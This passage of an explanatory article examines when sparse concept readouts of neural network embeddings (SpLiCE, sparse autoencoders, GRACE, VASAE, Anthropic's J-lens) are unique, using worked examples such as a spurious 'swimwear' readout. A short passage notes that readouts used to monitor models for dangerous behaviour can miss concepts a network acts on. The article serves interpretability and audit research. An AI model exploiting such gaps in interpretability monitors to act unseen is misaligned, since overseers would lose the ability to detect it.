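# When concept decompositions of neural representations are unique enough to trust in audits

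## What a concept readout is and what it means for one to be unique

A concept readout is a short list of named concepts, each with a weight, that describes how a neural network represents a particular input. For a seaside photograph, the list might be "woman 0.7, beach 0.7". Researchers compute these lists because the representation itself is a long string of numbers that nobody can read directly. Auditors, who check networks for bias, hidden faults or unsafe behaviour, can use the lists as evidence of what a network has detected. But several different lists often fit the same numbers about equally well, so an auditor who sees only one may report a concept that is missing from another list that fits just as well.

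### Embeddings, atoms and codes

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a vector, which is an ordered list of d numbers, with d typically in the hundreds or thousands. This vector is the input's embedding, though it is usually called an "activation" when it comes from one of the network's inner layers. Geometrically, it is an arrow in d-dimensional space. The standard measure of how closely two arrows agree is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

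Describing an embedding in words also requires a concept dictionary, a set of m vectors in the same space, each with a human-readable name. Each vector, called an atom, has length one, so its direction represents the concept and a separate weight gives how much of the concept is present. The vocabulary comes from signal processing, where the atoms were waveforms such as pure tones and short pulses. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) took the words "dictionary" and "atom" from earlier work by Mallat and Zhang.

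With the atoms a₁, …, aₘ side by side as the columns of a matrix C, the whole method rests on one line:

z ≈ Cw = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

Here z is the embedding and w is the list of m weights. If nearly all the weights are zero, w is a sparse code. Its support is the set of atoms with non-zero weights, which are the concepts present according to the readout. The residual, z − Cw, is the part of the embedding that the sum does not reproduce.

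Three atoms in three dimensions are enough to show most of what can go wrong:

| Atom | Vector |
|---|---|
| woman | (1, 0, 0) |
| beach | (0, 1, 0) |
| swimwear | (0.68, 0.68, 0.274) |

The swimwear atom overlaps with both the woman and beach atoms, as it plausibly would in a network trained on holiday pictures, and only its third coordinate is not shared with them. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.68. The dictionary's coherence, defined as the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, is therefore 0.68.

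Now take the embedding z = (0.707, 0.707, 0). Its third coordinate is zero, and swimwear is the only atom with a nonzero third coordinate, so swimwear must have zero weight in any exact sum. The only exact code is therefore 0.707 of woman plus 0.707 of beach. Each embedding likewise has only one exact code in any dictionary of exactly d atoms, none of which is a linear combination of the others.

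### More atoms than dimensions

Dictionaries that cover ordinary language are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the embedding has dimensions. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, for example, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used 15,000 one- and two-word concepts to read embeddings of 512 numbers. Exact codes in an overcomplete dictionary are not unique. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that a system with fewer equations than unknowns has infinitely many solutions if the atoms span the space.

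The reason is easy to see with one more atom. Add "holiday" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). There are now four atoms in three dimensions, and one of them is redundant, because 0.6 of woman plus 0.8 of beach gives holiday exactly. Any amount t of holiday can therefore enter the sum, as long as woman and beach give up what it supplies:

z = (0.707 − 0.6t) woman + (0.707 − 0.8t) beach + t holiday

Every value of t gives an exact code. Many methods forbid negative weights, since it is unclear what "minus tiger" would mean in a picture. That rule confines t to the range from 0 to 0.884, which still leaves a continuum of readouts with no error at all. (In other cases the ban on negative weights can leave a single exact code, or none.)

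Choosing between the codes requires a criterion other than fit. One old rule picks the code whose squared weights have the smallest sum. It always yields a single code, in this case 0.410 woman, 0.311 beach and 0.495 holiday. That code uses three concepts where two would do, which is typical of the rule. Chen and colleagues found that it tends to include every atom with any similarity to the signal, even when one atom could have produced the signal alone.

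The alternative is to prefer the sparsest code that fits, meaning the one with the fewest non-zero weights. Sparse codes are convenient because people can take in a list of ten concepts but not a list of ten thousand. The other reason to prefer them is the assumption that any one picture or sentence involves only a few of the concepts that pictures and sentences in general can involve. If that is right, a short code is more likely than a long one to resemble whatever produced the embedding. But the sparsest code is not always unique. With the four atoms above, no single atom reproduces z exactly, so sparsity narrows the continuum of codes to the two pairs that do so with positive weights: woman with beach (t = 0), and 0.177 of woman with 0.884 of holiday (t = 0.884).

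### Where the idea came from

Sparse coding entered the study of neural representation through research on the visual cortex. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small edges at particular positions and angles. They assumed that an image patch is a weighted sum of basis functions (atoms, in the present vocabulary), and had a program adjust those functions to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. They trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 functions had become small, oriented edge detectors much like those in the cortex, although neither the error nor the penalty was defined in terms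 of edges.

On artificial images with known sparse components, the same program recovered those components. This result matters here because the sparse code could be checked against the correct answer. The follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), concentrated on codes with more functions than dimensions. These functions overlap, and the sparseness penalty determines which of them enter the code.

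Moving from edges to concepts required the further idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in its embedding space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in a language model's embeddings, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed gender vector separated both pairs. Elhage and colleagues gave the linear representation hypothesis its current form in 2022, and the number of new papers using the term rose from 2 that year to 447 in 2025.

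The evidence for linear representation is mixed. Researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and many other concepts. They have also found days of the week arranged in a circle, which no single direction captures. Even the early analogy results depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well-defined only once someone specifies the model, layer, concept and data, and the evidence they collect strongly supports this.

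A concept readout z ≈ Cw requires concepts to be additive as well as to have directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three properties that researchers often conflate as "linear". A concept is linearly separable if a simple classifier can tell inputs that have it from inputs that lack it. It has a direction if its presence shifts embeddings in a consistent way. Concepts are additive if the vectors for simple ones sum to the vector for their combination. Separability is widespread in modern models, but it does not imply the other two. For example, a classifier might identify beach pictures perfectly even if "beach" moved the embedding one way in portraits and another way in landscapes. A successful classifier for "beach" is therefore weak evidence for a readout that lists beach as one ingredient among several.

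### When the sparsest answer is the wrong one

Real embeddings rarely equal a short sum of atoms exactly, so practical methods accept an approximate match. Bhalla and colleagues start from a natural rule, which is to take the code that uses the fewest atoms among those whose reconstructions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with the embedding, for some small ε.

We can apply this rule to the original three atoms, without holiday, and to z = (0.707, 0.707, 0), with a required match of 0.95. Woman and beach each reach 0.71 alone. Swimwear alone reaches 0.68 × 0.707 + 0.68 × 0.707 = 0.96, and passes. Woman plus beach matches perfectly but uses two atoms, so the rule returns only "swimwear".

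By construction, the embedding is woman plus beach, and swimwear has a weight of exactly zero in it. If the photograph shows a woman in a winter coat walking along the shore, the readout lists swimwear, which nobody is wearing, and omits both the woman and the beach. The method works as designed here, since it selects the sparsest code that meets the required match, and swimwear alone meets it. Raising the required match by 0.02, to 0.97, replaces the whole list, because swimwear and every pair that includes it then fail, and woman plus beach is the sparsest code left. An auditor may never have thought about this setting.

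Ranking the concepts by their similarity to the embedding and reading off the top ones is a shortcut that can mislead. With the same numbers, swimwear also comes first in this ranking. Chen and colleagues warned against treating such similarity scores as weights, because a score compares one atom with the whole signal, while a weight is how much of that atom goes into a sum with the others.

### Four meanings of "unique"

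Someone who calls a readout unique might be answering yes to any of these:

1. Does the solver, the program that computes w from z and C, return one output?
2. Is that output the only code of its sparsity that fits?
3. Does an independent repetition give the same answer?
4. Does the answer match what the network uses?

People slide from one of these to another easily, and a yes to any of them leaves the next one open.

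A method can return a single code even when other codes reconstruct the embedding equally well. The smallest-sum-of-squares rule returns one code for every embedding because the sum of squares is strictly convex, a property that has nothing to do with concepts. In the four-atom example, it returned a mixture of woman, beach and holiday, but infinitely many other mixtures of those three atoms are equally exact. A program that searches for the sparsest exact code with positive weights can also miss equally sparse alternatives. If it tries pairs of atoms in alphabetical order and stops at the first success, it will always return beach and woman. If the dictionary is in reverse alphabetical order, it will always return woman and holiday. An auditor who reran the program without changing the order would learn only that it is deterministic.

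Learning the dictionary from data does not close the gap. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary from activations together with an encoder that predicts the sparse codes. Training finds a code with low error and few active atoms. Several sparse factorisations can score about equally well on the training objective, so a good score does not establish what people want to claim, that the code equals the true concepts up to their order and scale. Statisticians would call the concepts "not identifiable", meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine them.

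Even when only one code fits, learning the dictionary again can change the readout. In the three-atom example at a tolerance of 0.95, swimwear is the only single atom that passes, so it is the unique sparsest support. Suppose we relearn the dictionary from a different random starting point (a seed), and the swimwear atom becomes (0.66, 0.66, 0.359) while the other two stay the same. The old and new swimwear atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.996, and most people would call them the same concept. But the new one matches z at only 0.93 and fails. Every pair that includes it also fails, so the sparsest remaining support is woman and beach. Each run has a unique sparsest support, but the two readouts have no concept in common.

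Dictionaries learned in practice differ between runs by much more than this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in one large SAE were shared across random seeds.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement across runs statistical identifiability. Their definition requires that, for any two trained versions f and f′ of a model, there is a simple transformation h such that f and h∘f′ (the second version after the transformation) differ by at most ε. Whether this guarantees the same readout depends on which transformations count as simple. Reordering the atoms doesn't affect a readout, because each atom keeps its name, but a rotation can change it. For example, rotating the plane of woman and beach by 45 degrees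 can place z, which was an equal mixture of the two, along a single axis. Two runs that agree up to a rotation can therefore give an auditor different lists.

Some disagreements between runs may also not be errors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that if a concept occupies a curved surface, as the days of the week do, then different runs may cover that surface with different, equally valid sets of atoms. This seems right, and it makes the method less to blame for the disagreement. But it does little to help an auditor who has to name the concepts, because it implies that there is no single correct list of atoms for such a concept.

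Finally, a method can give the same readouts in every run and still misdescribe the network. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example with blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers of the network read colour and shape separately. The embedding of a blue square is then the sum of two atoms, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with the four atoms "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" describes every object with one atom and no error, so a method that rewards sparsity will select it, whatever the seed. The readouts would be exact, sparse and the same in every run, but an auditor checking whether the network's decisions depend on colour would find no atom for colour. This thought experiment shows that agreement between runs cannot rule out such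 a failure, though it leaves open how often real dictionaries fail in this way.

Nelson and colleagues use "structural identifiability" to mean a match with some hidden ground truth in the process that generated the data. That ground truth can differ from what the network uses. In another of the Apollo post's examples, a model receives two numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but it treats them as independent. A careful analysis of the activations will find the curve, even though the model doesn't use it. An audit of the dataset may need to include the curve, but an audit of the model's behaviour should leave it out.

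*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for agreement with any ground truth, because if there is one right answer and two runs differ, at least one of them is wrong. One run may be right by luck, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The paper also gives a practical reason to start with repetition, since anyone can train a model twice and compare the results, whereas a comparison with the true concepts requires already having them.

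These distinctions matter to auditors because a readout tends to be reported as a plain statement about a system, which may go beyond what the calculation supports. Bhalla and colleagues found "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts for the "woman" class of CIFAR100, a standard collection of small labelled images. They confirmed the association by checking the pictures, at least 70 of which, out of 600, showed women in bikinis or underclothes, or partly undressed. For the embedding (0.707, 0.707, 0), the same word would have come from the overlap between atoms and a tolerance of 0.95. Without photographs to check, an auditor could have reported an association that the network does not have. The opposite mistake is at least as serious when the readout is used to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, because a list that looks complete can omit a concept the network acts on.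 Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as oversight. The swimwear example suggests why, because without identifiability a finding may reflect the dictionary or the tolerance rather than the network.

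## Choosing the concept dictionary

A readout can contain only the concepts in its dictionary, so the auditor's choice of dictionary limits every later finding. The auditor first chooses a list of concepts, then a vector to represent each one. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, is a good standard case because both the list and the vectors come from sources close to the network.

SpLiCE decomposes the embeddings of CLIP, a model whose image and text encoders output vectors of the same length. Training moves the vector of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The text encoder can therefore supply an atom for any word without anyone collecting labelled images. For example, its vector for "beach" should lie near the vectors of beach pictures.

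### From captions to 15,000 atoms

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images that developers have used to train most versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" material and counted the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the remaining captions. They then removed concepts so that no two had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also discarded any phrase whose embedding was that similar to the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds little to the words. The dictionary consists of the 10,000 most common remaining words and the 5,000 most common remaining phrases.

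Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that depended as little as possible on a curator's opinions or on one particular task. It still isn't neutral, because LAION has its own biases, as they acknowledge, and the filter adds another. An auditor who wants to know whether a model recognises pornography may find that the word list lacks the most useful words.

The limit of 0.9 removes near-duplicates but leaves a lot of overlap. The pruning rule would allow the overlap of 0.68 that produced the wrong "swimwear" readout in the three-atom example. Two atoms at the limit can be interchangeable. An embedding halfway between them has a similarity of 0.97 with each, so a method that requires a similarity of at least 0.95 could return either. The theorems that guarantee a unique sparse code need overlaps much smaller than 0.9.

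### The gap between images and text

CLIP's two encoders place images and texts in separate cones of the space, so they share it less neatly than the training goal suggests. Bhalla and colleagues embedded photographs and captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. Pairs of photographs had an average similarity of around 0.3, as did pairs of captions, but the average between a photograph and a caption was about zero.

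This is a serious problem for a method with nonnegative weights, because nonnegative combinations of text atoms always stay in the cone that the atoms span. If an image embedding were orthogonal to every atom, the best nonnegative code would be all zeros, and the readout would be empty.

SpLiCE corrects the offset between image and concept embeddings by centring them. It subtracts the average MSCOCO image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each atom, then rescales everything to length one. The average similarities within and between the two sets are then all about zero. A shared centre is necessary for the method to work, but it does not show that the "beach" atom points towards the embeddings of beach pictures.

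Centring also means that a readout describes how an image differs from the average MSCOCO image. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed that average, they got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which are mostly words about photographs in general. This is reassuring for everyday photographs, but an auditor who kept the same average when examining a model for X-rays would be subtracting the wrong average.

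Centring also changes the similarities between atoms. For 71 pairs of opposites, the average similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.14. Pruning has to come before centring, because the average concept is computed over the finished vocabulary. The similarity limit of 0.9 therefore applies to the atoms before centring, not to the centred atoms the solver uses. The coherence of the dictionary in use has to be measured after centring.

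The same figures support the ban on negative weights. Opposites have a similarity of 0.14, which makes them close to unrelated. A negative amount of "day" could pass for "night" if the two pointed in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word hardly helps, because the result still has a similarity of 0.61 with the original word after centring. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, reconstruction improved marginally, but the concepts matched human captions less well. Their dictionary therefore includes opposites as separate atoms. The drawback is that a readout can list only what is present, with no dependable way to express "not wearing a helmet".

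Later methods try to close the gap by fitting the atoms to data. *SCoCCA* (2026) learns its dictionary from paired image and text embeddings, while *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns a linear map from CLIP's space to a set of named directions that images and class labels share. These atoms may suit images better, but they also depend on the training data, so an auditor has to justify the choice of that data too.

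### Conditions for a short code to exist

Bhalla and colleagues set out four conditions that are together sufficient for an image embedding to be a short sum of concepts:

1. Images and captions are sparse in concepts, so that each involves only a few of the many concepts there are.
2. CLIP encodes these concepts and nothing else. Changes in lighting, camera angle or the choice between synonyms leave the embedding as it was.
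3. CLIP is linear in the concepts.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same concepts.

Let ωᵢ be the amount of concept i in a scene, and let cᵢ be the embedding of an image that contains only concept i. Linearity makes the scene's embedding equal to ω₁c₁ + … + ωₖcₖ. Sparsity leaves only a few terms in this sum, which makes the code short, and alignment lets the text vector for each concept replace its image vector. The full proof needs a fifth assumption, that the embedding of an individual word is the vector for its concept. The choice of dictionary has to satisfy this assumption. The assumption is doubtful for "bat", which has one embedding for both the animal and the sports equipment, and it fails for any concept without a word on the list.

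Nobody claims that the conditions hold exactly. Even if they did, they would guarantee only that a short code exists, and a second code can be just as short, as in the holiday example.

Bhalla and colleagues consider linearity the most critical condition. To test it, they placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank picture and another in the bottom right, embedded the combined picture, and solved for the weights on the two images' separate embeddings that best reproduced the combined embedding. If CLIP averages the two, both weights should be 0.5. Across three image collections, the mean weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the combined picture's embedding. Joining two captions end to end gave weights of 0.59 and 0.47 and a similarity of 0.88.

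A similarity of 0.76 is a rough fit, because the two images account for only about 58% (0.76²) of the squared length of the combined embedding. It is still much better than chance, since three unrelated images with pairwise similarities of 0.3 would give weights of 0.23 and a fit of 0.37. The test therefore supports approximate additivity for pictures placed side by side, but it provides little evidence about concepts that share one scene, such as a woman standing on a beach.

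### What reconstruction and classification scores measure

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the words themselves matter by comparing three dictionaries of 15,000 atoms each. The first held the LAION words, the second held random directions, and the third held directions fitted to reconstruct MSCOCO embeddings from sparse codes. They scored each dictionary on the cosine similarity between the original embedding and its reconstruction, and on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares a picture with sentences such as "A photo of a dog", one for each class, and picks the closest. Here, the reconstruction replaced the picture's embedding.

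The words often reconstructed the embeddings no better than the random directions did, but they clearly beat both other dictionaries on zero-shot classification and came close to CLIP itself.

A large enough set of random vectors can approximate any vector, which helps explain the first result. Suppose we split 15,000 random atoms in 512 dimensions into twenty groups of 750, then go through the groups one by one, picking the atom closest to the part of the embedding not yet reconstructed. By a rough calculation, the sum of those twenty atoms will have a cosine similarity of about 0.57 with the embedding, regardless of what the picture shows. A moderately good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the atoms' names mean anything. Auditors who report a reconstruction score should also report the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

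The second result is better evidence for the words. Random atoms lose information equally in all directions, while the word atoms preserve the part of the embedding that separates "a photo of a dog" from "a photo of a cat". Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test, since the atoms and the class sentences come from the same text encoder. But the test still shows that the short codes keep information people would call semantic.

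Bhalla and colleagues believe that the unexplained part is mostly non-semantic "noise", which would violate their second condition. They may be right, but the same scores could also arise if the unexplained part contained concepts that no short phrase names, or if images and text encoded the same concept in slightly different directions.

An auditor cannot tell from either score whether a different dictionary would have produced a different list. Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary of 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions, and it performed almost exactly like 10,000 words from LAION on both measures. The choice of vocabulary therefore seems to matter little for classification. But they compared accuracies, not the lists themselves, and two lists can lead to the same class label through different words.

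### Missing words and near-synonyms

SpLiCE can perform worse when its dictionary is missing a relevant word, as happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser and the American Staffordshire terrier, which are hard to describe in one or two words. Adding the class names to the dictionary improved SpLiCE's performance significantly. The experimenters could do this because they already knew the names, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault doesn't know which word to add.

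When the dictionary lacks the right word, the code has to use substitutes. Some are very good, such as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which SpLiCE gave for the curly-coated retriever and which fairly describe a black retriever with a poodle's coat. The kimono class is harder to interpret. "Doll" was its seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. "Doll" could also stand in for some detail of dress or pose that the vocabulary cannot express. These explanations have different consequences for an audit, and the readout alone cannot show which is correct.

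A larger vocabulary misses fewer concepts but has more phrases for the same one. Suppose a kitchen scene should get a weight of 0.6 on "kitchen", but the solver splits this evenly among four related phrases. Each gets 0.15, so an auditor who ignores weights below 0.2 will report no kitchen. Another solver might describe the picture equally well by putting the whole 0.6 on one phrase, and the auditor would then report the kitchen.

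Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute part of the problem to SpLiCE decomposing each input separately. The code for one kitchen video does not constrain the code for the next, so the solver can choose whatever words reduce the error in each case. They argue that this may encourage shortcuts and misses how concepts relate across inputs. Their alternative, GRACE, trains a single network to decompose every input.

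GRACE first computes the cosine similarity between the embedding and every concept. These scores alone are a poor readout because synonyms tend to make many of them positive at once. To calibrate them, GRACE multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the embedding. It then converts the results into positive weights that sum to one and takes the weighted sum of the concept vectors, after a learned rotation that helps reduce the gap between images and text.

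Unlike SpLiCE, GRACE is trained to produce reconstructions that are closer to their own originals than to other inputs, and that preserve the similarities between pairs of inputs. It does not have to reproduce each embedding exactly. Further training terms reward short codes and similar codes for inputs of the same category.

To measure redundancy, Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 clusters of related words, with a median of about 110 words in each. One cluster contains "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". They then counted how many clusters the 25 strongest concepts for each image class came from. The median was 16, and it fell to 9 when they removed the calibration step.

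This is good evidence that calibration reduces repetition. It does not show that SpLiCE is more repetitive, since the comparison is between two versions of GRACE. A varied list can also be wrong, because 25 unrelated wrong words would score very well.

The comparison with SpLiCE on other tests mostly favours GRACE. Across 610 pairs of videos, the distance between GRACE's readouts had a rank correlation of 0.56 with people's similarity ratings, against 0.51 for SpLiCE. When Peirone and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the main activity in a video from the weights, SpLiCE's weights gave more accurate predictions, with a mean average precision of 86% against 73% for GRACE's. But the SpLiCE classifiers used about 633 concepts, compared with 28 for GRACE, so their predictions would be much harder to interpret.

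An auditor should be careful with GRACE's consistency, because its training on images uses class labels to make codes within a class more alike. Peirone and colleagues report that "tokyo" is the strongest concept for rickshaws and that "chile" and "indonesia" rank high for volcanoes. These may well be real associations in the model, but if every rickshaw picture receives similar weights, part of that agreement could come from the training objective. Someone would have to look at the pictures to find out.

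Other researchers treat related words as an advantage. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) names directions in CLIP's weights with an algorithm that favours words related to those already chosen, because a coherent set is easier to interpret. Among several codes that fit about equally well, this method would tend to choose the one with several kitchen words, while a method that penalised redundancy would avoid it. Both preferences are reasonable, but they come from the methods rather than the network.

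Peirone and colleagues also varied the size of the vocabulary on the video task, which gives some idea of the price of a shorter list:

| Vocabulary | Concepts | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent verbs and nouns from the captions | 2,139 | 0.56 |
| Verbs and nouns in broader groups | 700 | 0.51 |
| List written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.52 |
| Full list pruned to keep 90% of its variance | 343 | 0.51 |
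| Full list pruned to keep 50% of its variance | 79 | 0.42 |

The 700-concept list merges "brush", "dust", "mop", "sanitize" and "scrub" into "clean". Merging barely affected how accurately text queries retrieved the right video. When the candidates came from different videos, accuracy was 81.4% with the merged list and 82.1% with the full one. Agreement with people fell more, presumably because people care about some of the distinctions that merging removes. GPT-5.4's list did slightly better than the merged one despite being shorter, so the number of words is not the only thing that matters.

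A practical compromise is to keep the large dictionary for the calculation but report clusters instead of individual concepts. "Something to do with kitchens" is a less specific finding than "kitchen pantry", but it still holds if the solver swaps one kitchen phrase for another. The clusters need checking too, since one of the 120 groups "staring" with "admiring", and an audit might depend on the difference.

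### Dictionaries for language models

The inner layers of a language model have no matching text encoder to turn words into atoms. Researchers usually learn the atoms with a sparse autoencoder, then name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Such methods also exist for CLIP. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with the learned dictionary in DN-CBM, which gives each atom the closest label from a vocabulary.

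Learned atoms can follow the data more closely, but their names are interpretations of examples. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), for instance, names its features from a list of 98,619 words. For the feature labeled "British", the top images show currency, buildings and food, while the top words are mostly the names of cities. "British" is a sensible summary, but an auditor reading the label cannot tell whether the image contained currency or food. A fixed dictionary at least keeps the same vector behind each name, so *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) could use SpLiCE's dictionary to compare text embeddings before and after training.

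For language models, an obvious fixed dictionary is the model's own list of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its input and output. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this dictionary on GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B by training an encoder to reconstruct activations from token embeddings alone. The average share of variance explained was negative for both models, which means that the reconstructions had a larger error than a constant guess. They also ruined the models' predictions, whereas SpLiCE's word dictionary preserves CLIP's classifications even though it reconstructs poorly.

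VASAE itself is a compromise in which the atoms are free to move but pay a penalty for straying from the tokens. For each atom dᵢ, it finds the token embedding w_v with the highest cosine similarity, and it adds the average of these similarities to the training goal:

loss = reconstruction error − λ × average over i of max_v cos(dᵢ, w_v)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. After training, each atom is named after its nearest token. With this extra term, VASAE explained the same share of variance as an ordinary sparse autoencoder (96.5% on GPT-2-small and 93.1% on Llama-3.1-8B).

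The names fit the atoms much better in some layers than in others. In GPT-2-small, between 89% and 94% of the atoms had a similarity of at least 0.8 with their token in every layer but the last, where 68.5% did. In Llama, the share was 92.8% in the first layer, lower in the middle, and unstable in the last. The atoms of an ordinary sparse autoencoder mostly had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, so naming them after their nearest token would be close to arbitrary.

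VASAE and the ordinary autoencoder thus give an example of two dictionaries that fit the same activations equally well but relate very differently to the vocabulary. However, it is unclear how much the well-named atoms contribute to that fit, because the alignment rate counts every atom, including any that are rarely or never used in a code, and the penalty applies to those too.

Even atoms that match a token well can share a name. In Llama's first layer, 119,016 well-aligned atoms shared 77,371 names. Two readouts that both contain "located" may refer to different atoms, so an auditor should record the atom's number as well as its name. Zhang and colleagues call the name a starting point for inspection. Finding out whether the model uses an atom named "located" for anything to do with location requires experiments on the model.

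### Naming activations by what they make a model say

Anthropic's "J-lens" (short for Jacobian lens) also has one vector per token, but it derives each vector from its effect on the model's output. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains, the method measures how a tiny change to an activation h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final layer at the same and later positions t′. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

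J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final-layer activations into token scores gives the J-lens vectors. The vector for "soccer" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "soccer" now or later in the text.

The set is overcomplete, and the paper states that there is "no unique way to decompose" an activation into these vectors. The researchers therefore look for a sparse nonnegative code, usually with at most 25 tokens. They also compared the J-lens codes with an equal number of random vectors, a control that SpLiCE's results show is needed. The codes never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the random vectors could explain.

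That small share can still have large effects. The researchers split each concept vector into a part that 16 J-lens vectors could express, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category and swapped one concept for another inside the model. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder. Some advantage is expected in a test of what the model says, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect the output. But the result shows that a readout can leave out most of an activation and still capture the part that matters for a particular behaviour.

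The vocabulary has known gaps. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, notes that many models write each digit of a number as a separate token, although they probably have a direction for twenty-two. The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *Sparse Readout Prism* that tokens are both too coarse and too fine. The token "bug" covers both an insect and a software fault, while synonyms and translations have different tokens for much the same idea.

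He and colleagues also found that a J-lens depends on the text used to fit it. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations of Ministral-3-8B, a language model from Mistral. The two lenses ranked different tokens first for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10% of prompts. In another model, Qwen3.5-9B, a prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom gave "London" with the English lens and the Chinese word for London with the Chinese lens.

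An auditor could treat those two answers as the same finding, and many of the disagreements may be similarly harmless. To check, He and colleagues broke the token scores down into learned features that different tokens can share. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 60–61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen. In the remaining cases, changing the fitting text changed more than the label's language.

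## Checking whether theory guarantees a single answer

Once the dictionary is chosen, an auditor can ask whether a short code has rivals, meaning other codes that are at least as short and fit as well. Recovery guarantees are theorems that rule out rivals under stated conditions. The relevant ones assume an exact sum, z = Cw, with no residual, which is the most favourable case for an auditor. Even in this case, for a dictionary with overlaps like SpLiCE's, the guarantee that is easy to compute covers only codes with a single concept. Other results suggest that much longer codes are often unique, but they depend on assumptions that word dictionaries don't satisfy.

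### Spark

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with all weights nonzero, gives the zero vector. In the four-atom example, 0.6 × woman + 0.8 × beach − holiday = 0 and no two atoms are parallel, so the spark is 3.

If an embedding has an exact code with fewer than spark/2 atoms, then every other exact code uses more atoms. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that w and w′ are different codes for the same embedding. Then C(w − w′) = 0, so the non-zero entries of w − w′ mark a dependent set of atoms, and there must be at least as many of them as the spark. An entry of w − w′ can be non-zero only where w or w′ is non-zero. Therefore:

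(atoms in w) + (atoms in w′) ≥ spark

If w uses fewer than half the spark, w′ has to use more than half.

With a spark of 3, the theorem covers only codes with one atom. It could not cover two, because woman with beach and woman with holiday both reproduce z = (0.707, 0.707, 0). The limit is equally tight in general. If we write the linear dependence among the atoms of a smallest dependent set as an equation and move half of its terms to the other side, the two sides are different codes for the same vector, each with about spark/2 atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues find the theorem surprising because anyone who knows the spark can confirm that a code is the sparsest by counting its atoms, without searching through the alternatives.

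The spark can be as high as d + 1, and a dictionary of random directions reaches this maximum with probability 1. In 512 dimensions the maximum is 513, so every exact code with up to 256 atoms is unique. The vectors that a text encoder gives to 15,000 words are also unlikely to be exactly dependent in small groups, so a readout of 30 concepts is probably unique if it reproduces the representation exactly.

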